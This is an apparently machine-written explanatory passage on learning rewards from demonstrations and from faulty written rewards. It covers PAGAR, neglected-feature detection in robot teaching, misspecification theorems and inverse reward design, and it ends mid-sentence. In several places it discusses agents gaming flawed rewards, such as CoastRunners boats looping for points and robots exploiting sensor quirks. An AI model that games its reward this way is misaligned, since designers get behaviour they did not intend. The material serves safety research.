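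### Minimising the worst regret

PAGAR begins by giving each reward r a score for how well it fits the demonstrations. In the simplest version, the score is

fit(r) = (return of the demonstrations under r) − (highest return of any policy under r)

PAGAR keeps every reward whose fit is at least a threshold δ. With δ = −0.5, for example, it keeps every reward under which no policy beats the demonstrations by more than 0.5. Lowering δ lets in more rewards.

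The regret of a policy π under a reward r is how much return it misses:

regret(π, r) = max U_r(π′) − U_r(π)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. PAGAR looks for the policy whose largest regret over the whole set is as small as possible, a rule known as minimax regret. An alternative would be to maximise the lowest return over the set, but that answer can change if someone adds a constant to all the returns under one of the rewards. Regret doesn't change, because the constant cancels. Multiplying a reward by ten does multiply its regret by ten, however, so rewards with large numbers have more influence on the result.

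The table shows the rule applied to the two-state task, with no discounting and the reward for B counted once to keep the numbers simple. Under ω = 1, action 2 earns 1.248 on average, which is the expected number of steps in A, and action 1 earns 0. Under ω = 0, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0.248.

| Probability of action 2 | Regret if only A pays (ω = 1) | Regret if only B pays (ω = 0) | Larger regret | Task |
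|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | Fails |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Succeeds |
| 0.624 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Succeeds |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Fails |

No value of ω in between causes a larger regret than these two, so the agent should choose action 2 with probability 0.624. This probability lies between 0.5 and 0.665, and the agent completes the task.

The result depends on the threshold. Zhou and Li use the maximum-entropy measure of fit, on which the best-fitting reward scores about 2.8. If the threshold is close to 2.8, only rewards similar to that one qualify, and the agent still always chooses action 2. The probability of choosing action 2 falls as the threshold drops, and the agent succeeds once the threshold is below 1.1. In the simplified calculation, this requires accepting rewards with ω below about 0.06, which are almost the opposite of the best-fitting one.

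### Two policies and a moving reward

In larger problems, nobody can list all the rewards that fit or calculate the highest return under each. PAGAR therefore trains two policies. The protagonist is the policy that the designers will eventually use. The antagonist stands in for the best possible policy under the current reward, so its lead over the protagonist is an estimate of the protagonist's regret. Each round goes as follows:

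1. Both policies act in the environment, and the program records their runs.
2. The antagonist trains to maximise the current reward.
3. The protagonist trains on the same reward, using the antagonist's runs as well as its own.
4. The program changes the reward to increase the antagonist's lead. A penalty applies if the new reward's fit to the demonstrations falls below the threshold.

The protagonist can't do well by exploiting a quirk of one reward, because the program will then look for another reward that fits the demonstrations but on which the protagonist does badly. The estimate of regret depends on how well the antagonist performs, so if the antagonist is stuck, the estimate will be too low.

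PAGAR outputs the protagonist policy. Zhou and Li prove that minimising the worst-case regret is equivalent to maximising a mixture of rewards whose proportions depend on the policy, so the designers don't get a single recovered reward to inspect or reuse elsewhere.

### When PAGAR is guaranteed to avoid failure

Suppose there are 100 possible policies, of which ten are acceptable. A reward is aligned here if it ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, so the top ten policies under an aligned reward are exactly the acceptable ones. If at least one reward in the set is aligned, a policy that is in the top ten under every reward in the set must be acceptable, even if nobody knows which reward is the aligned one.

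The theorem in Zhou and Li's earlier version uses the success and failure ranges from their definition of alignment. It assumes that the set contains an aligned reward and sets two further conditions:

- For the aligned rewards, the success range and the failure range are both narrower than the gap between them.
- Some policy lies in the success range of every aligned reward, and its regret under every misaligned reward is smaller than the gap.

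PAGAR's policy then stays out of the failure range of every aligned reward in the set.

The repaired vacuum reward shows why. Its success range is 9.9 to 10 and its failure range is 0 to 9, so the gap between them is 0.9. A policy in the failure range has a regret of more than 1 under this reward. If some other policy has a regret below 0.9 under every reward in the set, the failing policy can't have the smallest worst-case regret, and PAGAR will not choose it. The vacuum's failure range is far wider than the gap, which violates the first condition, but the proof doesn't rely on that part of the condition.

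A policy can stay out of the failure range and still not succeed, as with the vacuum policy whose return of 9.5 lies in the gap and fails the owners' check. A second theorem guarantees success, but it needs a policy whose regret is smaller than the width of the success range under every reward in the set, including the misaligned ones. For the vacuum, the regret must be below 0.1. Zhou and Li think it reasonable to assume that the expert's own policy has low regret throughout the set. That assumption becomes less plausible as the threshold falls. If the set contains both a reward and its exact opposite, no policy can do well under both.

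They also prove that PAGAR does no harm if the best-fitting reward was already aligned, as long as the designers lower the threshold by no more than the width of that reward's success range. In the two-state task, the threshold had to fall from 2.8 to 1.1 before the agent succeeded. The designers would need to know whether the best-fitting reward is already aligned, but they can't tell from how well it fits the demonstrations.

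Neither theorem covers the two-state task, because no reward is aligned with it. PAGAR succeeds there because a compromise between two wrong rewards happens to fall in the right range. If the task had required visiting A with probability at least 0.63, the same compromise would have failed, even though another policy would have succeeded.

### Mazes and simulated robots

Zhou and Li tested PAGAR in two kinds of maze, using a success signal that the agent did not train on. In one, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target. In the other, it has to find the opening in a wall. The objects and openings change position in every run, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it.

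PAGAR was compared with three other methods. GAIL trains a network to distinguish the agent's steps from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for steps that look like the demonstrator's. VAIL works the same way but limits how much information the network can use. Both can be combined with PAGAR, but IQ-Learn can't because it doesn't learn an explicit reward.

With ten demonstrations, the PAGAR versions needed fewer training steps than the other methods to learn to reach the target. PAGAR combined with VAIL also learned much faster than VAIL alone when each had a single demonstration. Zhou and Li report smoothed learning curves but no final success rates, so it is hard to judge how often each method still failed.

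The transfer test is closest to the problem of a reward that stops working in a new environment. Zhou and Li used ten demonstrations from the maze with one wall to train agents in mazes with more walls and in one with four rooms. They report that PAGAR did better than all three other methods. They call this setting "zero-shot", although the agents trained in the new mazes and lacked only demonstrations from them. The reward that best separates the agent's steps from the demonstrator's can penalise anything that looks unlike the old maze, whether or not it matters for reaching the target. Other rewards in the set may put less weight on appearance, which is a likely reason for PAGAR's advantage.

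The results on simulated robots are less relevant to misalignment. When Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with GAIL or VAIL, the combination usually reached about the same performance in fewer rounds. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it needed half as many. But each round trains two policies instead of one, so it saves much less computation. Zhou and Li also set the threshold to admit only the best-fitting rewards in all but one of these tasks. Their theory implies that PAGAR and ordinary IRL should then have the same solutions, at least in the simplest version, so the faster learning probably comes from the training procedure and not from considering a wider set of rewards. IQ-Learn did poorly on one robot, Walker2d, but apparently beat PAGAR by a large margin on HalfCheetah.

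They also added PAGAR to RECOIL, a method that learns from fixed recordings without practicing in the environment. The scores are averages over four training runs, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

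The average improvement is 6 points, half of which comes from HalfCheetah, where RECOIL's results varied widely from run to run. This version adds the search for difficult rewards to the usual training objective with a fixed weight of 0.001, and it has no threshold.

### Where a success check is still needed

Designers have to choose the threshold themselves. Zhou and Li recommend starting with a small set of rewards and adjusting it according to how well the trained agent does. In the mazes, they ended up with different thresholds for GAIL and VAIL. This adjustment requires a success check, so the demonstrations alone are not enough to set up the method.

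The set must also contain a suitable reward. Lowering the threshold can't add a feature that the designers left out, such as the political cost of lockdowns.

Minimax regret can produce a policy that fails the task even if the right reward is in the set, as the racing boat shows. On a course without a lagoon, nine people raced and one drifted, and every pair of weights that added up to 2.20 fitted these demonstrations equally well. Racing earns 2.20 under every pair. If neither weight can be negative, looping in the lagoon earns between 0, when only finishing counts, and 2.64, when only targets count. Always racing therefore has a worst regret of 0.44. Racing in five runs out of six and looping in the sixth reduces this to 0.37, the lowest possible. Minimax regret therefore produces a boat that finishes 83% of the time, which fails if the owner wants it to finish nine times in ten. The theorem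 that guarantees success doesn't apply, because it requires a policy with a regret below 0.22 under every pair. No threshold can help either, because all the pairs fit the demonstrations equally well.

Other ways of choosing a policy from the same set of rewards would work better here. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also starts from the set of all rewards consistent with the demonstrations, but uses its centroid, or average. For the boat, the average is 1.10 for targets and 1.10 for finishing, and a boat that maximises it always races. So does a boat that maximises its lowest return over the set, as Armstrong's agent did with two candidate rewards. But if the boat had time to hit 24 targets in the lagoon, looping would earn 2.64 under the average weights, and a boat that maximises the average would loop every time. *Inverse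 Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies such sets to demonstrators who do not act optimally.

A success check helps more than a better rule for choosing. If someone sees the boat loop once in the original lagoon and marks the run as worse than a race, that judgment rules out every pair with a weight above 1.83 for targets. Racing is then the best behavior under all the remaining pairs. Its regret is therefore zero, and minimax regret produces a boat that races every time.

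## Imperfect demonstrators: a robot-arm study and the theorems on wrong assumptions

Demonstrations can also mislead when the person giving them overlooks something. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about a nearby laptop. The recovered reward then gives the laptop too little weight, so the robot carries the cup too close to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this example to introduce a robot that estimates which features its teacher neglected and asks for new demonstrations of them.

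### Separating attention from importance

The noisily rational model assumes that people take equal care over every feature. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature i its own attention level βᵢ. If θᵢ is the weight the person really gives the feature and φᵢ is its total over a run, then

P(run) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Attention and weight appear only as a product, so a person who gives the laptop a weight of 1 but an attention of 0.1 behaves exactly like one who gives it a weight of 0.1 and full attention. If the attention is zero, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

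To find neglected features, the method looks at how much each feature varies. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it at about the same value from run to run, while a neglected feature varies widely. The method works as follows:

1. Calculate the variance of each feature across the demonstrations.
2. Compare it with the variances that simulated demonstrators produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it.
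3. Calculate the probability of every possible set of neglected features, and pick the most probable set.
4. Tell the person which features these are, and ask for demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Learn one reward from all the demonstrations. For the new ones, assume high attention to the named features and low attention to the rest. For the original ones, assume the reverse.

Suppose the cup passes the laptop at distances of 12, 35, 20, 48 and 25 centimetres in five demonstrations, with a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. If the distances typically vary by 8 centimetres for simulated demonstrators who pay attention to the laptop and by 15 for those who ignore it, the observed spread is about six times as likely if the teacher ignored the laptop. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the teacher ignored it is now 86%.

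A feature may also vary because the person doesn't care about it. The robot therefore has to ask, but too many questions would waste the person's time. Merker and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. If the model removes a feature that matters, the robot will never ask about it.

The first test of the method used a simulated arm and four features: the cup's tilt, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot requested. When the teacher had ignored one feature, the method recovered a better reward than asking about random features did, and it came close to a version that knew which feature the teacher had ignored. When the teacher had ignored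 two, the method still did better than asking about random features, but how much better depended on the pair.

Ignoring a feature did not always do much harm. When the teacher ignored height above the table, the recovered reward was already good before any questions, because runs that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. The simulated teachers followed the attention model that the method assumes, so these tests could not show whether real people follow it.

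### What happened with twelve people

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. All the participants knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and from people. The robot began with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the person or the laptop. Each participant added three demonstrations for each of these two tasks under three conditions. In the first, the robot named the neglected feature. In the second, it carried the mug according to its current reward, so the participant could see what was wrong. In the third, it only asked for a demonstration.

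The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the recovered reward. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.02 is 2% of the difference between the worst and the best runs.

| What participants got before demonstrating | Change |
|---|---|
| The name of the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| A view of the robot's own run | −0.016 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |

Watching the robot did not improve the demonstrations, which were statistically indistinguishable from those given with no guidance. Participants who had watched often misidentified the neglected feature. This is a problem for any procedure that shows people a failure and relies on them to respond with a useful demonstration. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning, for example, assumes that a person who notices a mistake will then demonstrate the best policy.

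The improvement in the top row depended on the attention levels in step 5. Merker and colleagues used these levels only when the robot had named a feature, because otherwise they didn't know what the participants were supposed to focus on. When they gave all the features equal attention, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, about as much as in the other two situations. When they used the levels from step 5 in all three situations, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the gain therefore came from specifying for the learning algorithm which feature was neglected in the original demonstrations. The study does not show that the explanation alone produced more useful demonstrations.

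The participants' movements may explain why equal attention did harm. When the robot said it was unsure about people, participants let the other features vary more. For example, the standard deviation of the distance to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as with no guidance. Ordinary IRL treats such variation as a sign that people don't care about the laptop.

The explanations were also ambiguous. Some participants responded to the robot's uncertainty about the laptop by keeping the arm as far from it as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than before. A robot that named the feature and showed the behaviour it was referring to might avoid this confusion.

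The study had a small sample of twelve people. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detection step with human teachers. The explanations did not significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred the explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

The method's questions can only cover features on its list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when a relevant feature is missing from the list. In one example, a woman pushes a robot arm away because it is carrying a cup too close to her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but her push also happens to lower the arm a little. An ordinary learning rule therefore increases the weight for staying close to the table.

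Bobu and colleagues check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features that the robot does have. They calculate u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compare it with the actual push u:

β̂ = k / (2(|u|² − |u\*|²))

Here k is the number of directions in which a person can push. A large β̂ means the push was close to the most efficient one, so a known feature probably explains it.

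Suppose there are only two directions, sideways and down. A push of 4 units sideways and 1 down lowers the arm as much as a push of 1 unit straight down. The β̂ of the first push is 2/(2 × (17 − 1)), or about 0.06. The woman probably wouldn't have pushed so hard to the side if she had wanted the arm lower. A push of 0.2 units sideways and 1 down has a β̂ of 25, which is consistent with her wanting the arm closer to the table.

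To find out which values are typical, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature of the arm's movement, and calculated β̂ both with and without that feature on the robot's list. The values were significantly higher when the feature was on the list. The robot can use these data to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature on its list. The ordinary rule changes the weights in proportion to the change in the features. The new rule multiplies this update by a factor close to 1 if the push probably concerns a listed feature and close to 0 if it probably doesn't.

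In a second experiment, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The two rules did equally well when the robot had the relevant feature. When it lacked the feature, the new rule kept the arm's movement significantly closer to what the participants had been asked to produce. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule.

The woman still doesn't get what she wants, because the robot ignores her push instead of learning to keep its distance. A series of unexplained pushes could at least show the designers that a feature is missing, as political cost was in the epidemic simulator, but not which one. The test may also treat a clumsy push about the table as irrelevant, and it will mistake a push straight down by someone who only wants a clear view for a request to move closer to the table.

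### Which wrong assumptions do no harm

People depart from simple models in many ways besides neglecting features. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which departures still allow IRL to recover a usable reward, assuming unlimited data.

Suppose a demonstrator with true reward R produces behaviour g(R), but the algorithm assumes that the behaviour would be f(R). The algorithm looks for a reward R′ that explains the behaviour it observes, so that f(R′) = g(R). The wrong assumption does no harm if R′ always has the same best policies as R. A stricter standard requires R′ to rank all policies in the same order as R. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that the stricter standard may be more appropriate in complex environments, where training may not find the best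 policy.

The table shows which mistakes three common behaviour models tolerate. Here, the noisily rational model applies to each action separately rather than to whole runs. Maximum causal entropy is a later form of Ziebart's method.

| Assumed behaviour | Tolerated if only the best policies matter | Tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Noisily rational | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most common and every action sometimes occurs | Wrong noise level |
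| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong noise level |

All these results follow from the lemma that a mistaken model of the demonstrator is harmless exactly when the demonstrator behaves like someone who fits that model and whose reward differs only in ways that don't matter. No mistake is harmless under the optimal model, because a perfect demonstrator takes the same actions under any two rewards with the same best policies. Any different behaviour therefore points to a reward with different best policies.

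The noisily rational model tolerates more errors because it gives the highest value to the most common action. If eight people in ten race the boat, the model ranks racing highest whether the other two chose at random or misjudged the course. But if six in ten loop in the lagoon because they misread the map, it ranks looping highest.

A designer can preserve the whole ranking by multiplying a reward by a positive number, adding a safe progress bonus, or shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Only the multiplication changes how a noisily rational person behaves, and it has the same effect as changing the noise level. The model is therefore robust to a wrong noise level but to no other wrong assumption.

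### Slightly wrong discount factors

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.96, but the algorithm assumes 0.95. Adding a bonus of 0.95g(s′) − g(s) to the reward makes no difference to behaviour at 0.95, so the algorithm can't tell whether the recovered reward should include it. At 0.96, the bonuses over a run add up to

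−g(s₀) + (0.95 − 0.96) × (g(s₁) + 0.96 g(s₂) + 0.96² g(s₃) + …)

If g is −1,000 in the lagoon and 0 elsewhere, each step the agent takes in the lagoon after entering it adds about 10 points before discounting. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.96 could circle there forever.

Training the agent at 0.95 doesn't solve the problem. Two people whose rewards differ by a bonus with a factor of 0.96 behave identically, so the algorithm cannot tell them apart. At 0.95, however, the best policies for their rewards may differ, in which case no single answer can be right for both.

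These theorems require exactly the same best policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate initially expected it to give one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of any error in the dynamics.

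Small errors in the observed behaviour can distort the inferred reward even more. Suppose one person values racing 0.01 above drifting and another values it 0.01 below. Under the noisily rational model with only these two options, the first races 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their rewards are opposites, but it would take more than 100,000 demonstrations to tell with 95% confidence which person gave them. Skalse and Abate prove that every behaviour model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour has this weakness.

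All these results are worst-case, so they rule out a guarantee for every possible reward but don't show that IRL usually fails. The rewards of people who care strongly about a task are much easier to infer than those of the two people in this example, and few designers would believe in a hidden bonus worth hundreds of points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards can remove some of the problem cases. For example, if only one transition has a reward, such as crossing the finishing line, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But the true reward must be among those the designers allow.

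The results also matter less for imitation. Viano and colleagues' upper bound on the return one trained policy loses, which the PAGAR papers cite, shrinks to zero as the two environments become more alike. The distance used here depends instead on how the recovered reward ranks all policies. A reward can produce a good policy in one environment and still be an unreliable description of what people want.

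### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Some people choose the worse action most of the time, which the noisily rational model cannot account for. In an essay on IRL with misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. If she were rational, she would write it on the first day or not at all.

Suppose Alice loses 1 point for a day's work and gains 2.5 points a day later for finishing the paper. She discounts the near future steeply, so points one day away count for a half and points two days away for a third. On any day before the last, working at once is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25, while working tomorrow seems worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 ≈ 0.33. She puts the work off every day until the deadline, when she must choose between 0.25 and nothing. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting.

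Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on Alice's choices. After she had waited six days, a model that assumed noisy but otherwise optimal behaviour assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she wrote it, the model's estimate of its value returned only to about where it had started, because the model treated her whole pattern of choices as noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

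Wrong assumptions about what people know cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew the opening hours may infer that they wanted a walk.

The model that best predicts a person's behaviour won't necessarily identify their goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work is right on 99% of the days. If that model gives boring work a probability of 99% each day, a model with the correct goal has to assign an average probability of about 94.6% to the person's actual behaviour to match its likelihood. Small errors about how the person pursues the goal could therefore make the correct model fit the behaviour worse than the wrong one.

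One could object that the details of the work would reveal its purpose, so a model with the right goal would predict them better. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but point out that simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

Even a model that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly may be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans's last example is Bob, a smoker who would carry on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, but he may smoke only because he is addicted. One suggestion is to learn from the choices people make after careful thought, advice or a trial period, but Steinhardt and Evans think it is hard to turn this into a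 safe and practical algorithm.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from irrationality

Bob's case is an example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

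They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always follows the observed policy. Behaviour therefore says nothing about the reward unless the observer assumes something about the planner. For example, all these descriptions fit a person who always races:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
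|---|---|
| To finish | Chooses the best course |
| Not to finish | Chooses the worst course for that goal |
| Nothing | Races regardless |
| To take whatever action this person takes in each state | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

A course with a lagoon could show whether people valued targets or finishing. But the four descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere, so no new course can distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the worst-case result Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted rewards also applies here.

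When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here either. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs, so the description of a person who wants not to finish and plans badly is almost as short as the sensible one. The explanations in the bottom two rows of the table need only the policy and a few lines of code.

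They also argue that the sensible description is longer than these. It has to record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People disagree about such judgments, and the same person may answer differently on another day.

This part of the argument is weaker. Human behaviour is so complicated that a long description of goals and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. A program that stores the policy and adds an empty reward would then be only slightly longer than this sensible description, and the difference could disappear in another programming language. The reversed description would also be almost as simple as the sensible one, so simplicity would be an unreliable basis for a high-stakes decision.

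Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that can't be learned from observation alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them. The designers of a failing agent may need only weak ones. If they assume that the demonstrators were trying to do the task and usually chose well, they can dismiss the idea that people race in order not to finish. A success check works similarly if the person marking the runs is honest and competent.

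### Limits on how bad the demonstrators are

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a weaker assumption than a full behaviour model. For each demonstrator k, the designers state a limit εₖ on how much return that person loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps every reward r for which

(highest return under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ εₖ

holds for all demonstrators. PAGAR sets a similar limit, but a single one for all the demonstrations together. The limits only make sense if all the rewards have the same scale, because otherwise anyone could satisfy them by making the reward tiny.

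In the boat game, suppose that neither weight is negative and that the two add up to 1. Racing then always has a return of 1, and looping has a higher return if the weight for targets is above 0.83. Now suppose that the person wants only to finish, and consider two demonstrators:

- Ann races in eight runs out of ten, loops in one and drifts in one. Her limit is 0.2. This leaves every weight for targets up to 0.93, including some that favour looping.
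- Ben races in nine runs out of ten and drifts in one. His limit is 0.1. This removes every weight for targets above 0.83.

Under all the remaining rewards, racing is at least as good as looping, although neither Ann nor Ben raced every time.

The paper proves that this can work in general. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards, and if the limits are correct, it never removes the true one. The demonstrators don't have to come close to the best policy as long as together they rule out every seriously wrong reward. Ben, for example, is already at his limit if only finishing counts, so any reward that makes looping better than racing puts him over it and is ruled out.

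The researchers tested this in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked past the other 19. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest return under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, but with maximum-entropy IRL it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. At each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators missed the shortcut, so a method that gives the highest reward to common behaviour learned a reward that favoured missing it.

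They found a similar pattern with a language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the reward recovered by the new method scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32% across the tests with one to five demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

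The method still leaves many candidate rewards, including the useless one that assigns the same value to everything. The researchers therefore pick the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy the designers know is much worse, such as acting at random.

The designers also have to know the limits. If they don't, the paper recommends starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on separate validation data. Limits that are too tight can remove the true reward. If the designers had overestimated Ann's skill and given her a limit of 0.1, only one reward would have remained, with a weight of 0.83 for targets and 0.17 for finishing. Under that reward, looping is exactly as good as racing, so the boat might never finish.

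## Using the faulty reward as evidence of what was meant

A faulty reward usually contains useful information, but inverse reinforcement learning discards it and starts again from what people do. The CoastRunners score correctly ranked racing above drifting, and the vacuum's nozzle reward showed that its owners cared about dirt. Designers who keep the old reward and work out what its author was trying to achieve may need less help from people.

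### A reward as an observation

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal, much as IRL treats a demonstration. In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward that works well in the places she has in mind, which contain only grass, dirt and targets. The robot later encounters lava, and because the reward has no penalty for lava, a robot that follows it literally drives straight across.

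The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. A reward with a large lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps as the one she wrote, so she had no reason to prefer either. The missing penalty therefore doesn't show that she is happy for the robot to cross lava.

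Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w. Let φ̃ be the average features of a robot that follows the written reward w̃ in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, and β measures how good she is at choosing. This is the noisily rational demonstrator again, except that the person chooses a reward instead of a run. Bayes' rule turns it round:

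P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map has one route over dirt and one over grass. Alice's preferred route is worth 1 and the other 0. The table lists three possible true rewards, all equally likely at first, and Alice could have written any of them. She writes the first, and β is 2.

| Possible true reward | Probability that Alice writes the first reward | Probability afterwards |
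|---|---|---|
| Prefers dirt, doesn't mind lava | 0.47 | 45% |
| Prefers dirt, hates lava | 0.47 | 45% |
| Prefers grass, doesn't mind lava | 0.11 | 10% |

The 0.47 is e²/(e² + e² + 1), because two of the three rewards would send the robot over dirt. The reward Alice wrote is good evidence about grass but provides no evidence about lava. A higher β would make the third reward even less likely, but the first two would remain equally likely. The method would also ignore a lava penalty Alice had added on purpose if her training map had no lava.

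Z(w) is hard to calculate because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use two approximations. In one, they sum over only a random sample of rewards. In the other, they run the robot on the written reward in the training environment, treat its behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice, and apply maximum-entropy IRL. With the second approximation, the written reward can't provide more information than demonstrations on the same maps would.

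### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot now has several plausible rewards and has to pick a route. Suppose crossing the lava earns 8 if Alice doesn't mind lava and 5 if she does, while a detour earns 6 either way. Crossing earns 6.5 on average, so a robot that maximises the average crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

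The worst case depends on where each reward has its zero, a problem that PAGAR avoids by using regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured each reward relative to a reference point. The average features from the training map worked best as this reference point, which they attributed to the similarity between training and test maps. They also found it safer to take the worst reward separately at each step than to pick one worst reward for the whole route, because a limited sample of rewards may not include one that penalises every dangerous terrain.

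In the experiments, lava covered about 5% of each test map, and the researchers counted the runs in which the robot touched it. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature for it. A second test imitated reward hacking with two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, on which both sensors agreed.

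In a harder test, the robot had no lava feature. It saw only 50 numbers for each cell, and their typical values depended on the terrain. The cautious robot still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of these numbers. All versions of the robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

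A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method shows where the old reward can't be trusted, but not what Alice would want there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will have to ask. They used a simulated designer in their experiments and left for later work tests with people, who may make systematic mistakes.

The method also depends on specifying the right training environment. If OpenAI had chosen the CoastRunners score with an ordinary race in mind, the weight for finishing would remain uncertain, and a cautious boat would race. But if someone specified the course with the lagoon as the training environment, the method would treat the looping as good behaviour and infer that the designers wanted it.

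### When the designer misunderstands the robot's world

Inverse reward design looks for one true reward that holds both in the designer's environment and in the new one. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Expectation Alignment* that such a reward may not exist. In their example, one switch takes a robot to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed up the switches. The supervisor would therefore approve only rewards that make the robot press the wrong switch. This argument requires the reward to depend on which switch the robot presses, because a reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch leads there.

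They therefore define misspecification by what the person expects to happen. An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states, such as "never enter the study" or "reach the kitchen". A reward is misspecified if both of these conditions hold:

- In the world as the person imagines it, every policy the person thinks the reward could lead to meets all the expectations.
- In the robot's real world, at least one optimal policy for the reward breaks an expectation.

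A full list of people's expectations could be very long, and people writing one leave out things they think can't happen, such as a robot jumping onto the table.

The algorithm reconstructs the list from the reward. It assumes that the robot knows how the person pictures the world, that the person expects optimal behaviour, and that each expectation names a state to visit or a state to avoid. It relies on linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are x(s, a), the discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. They must satisfy

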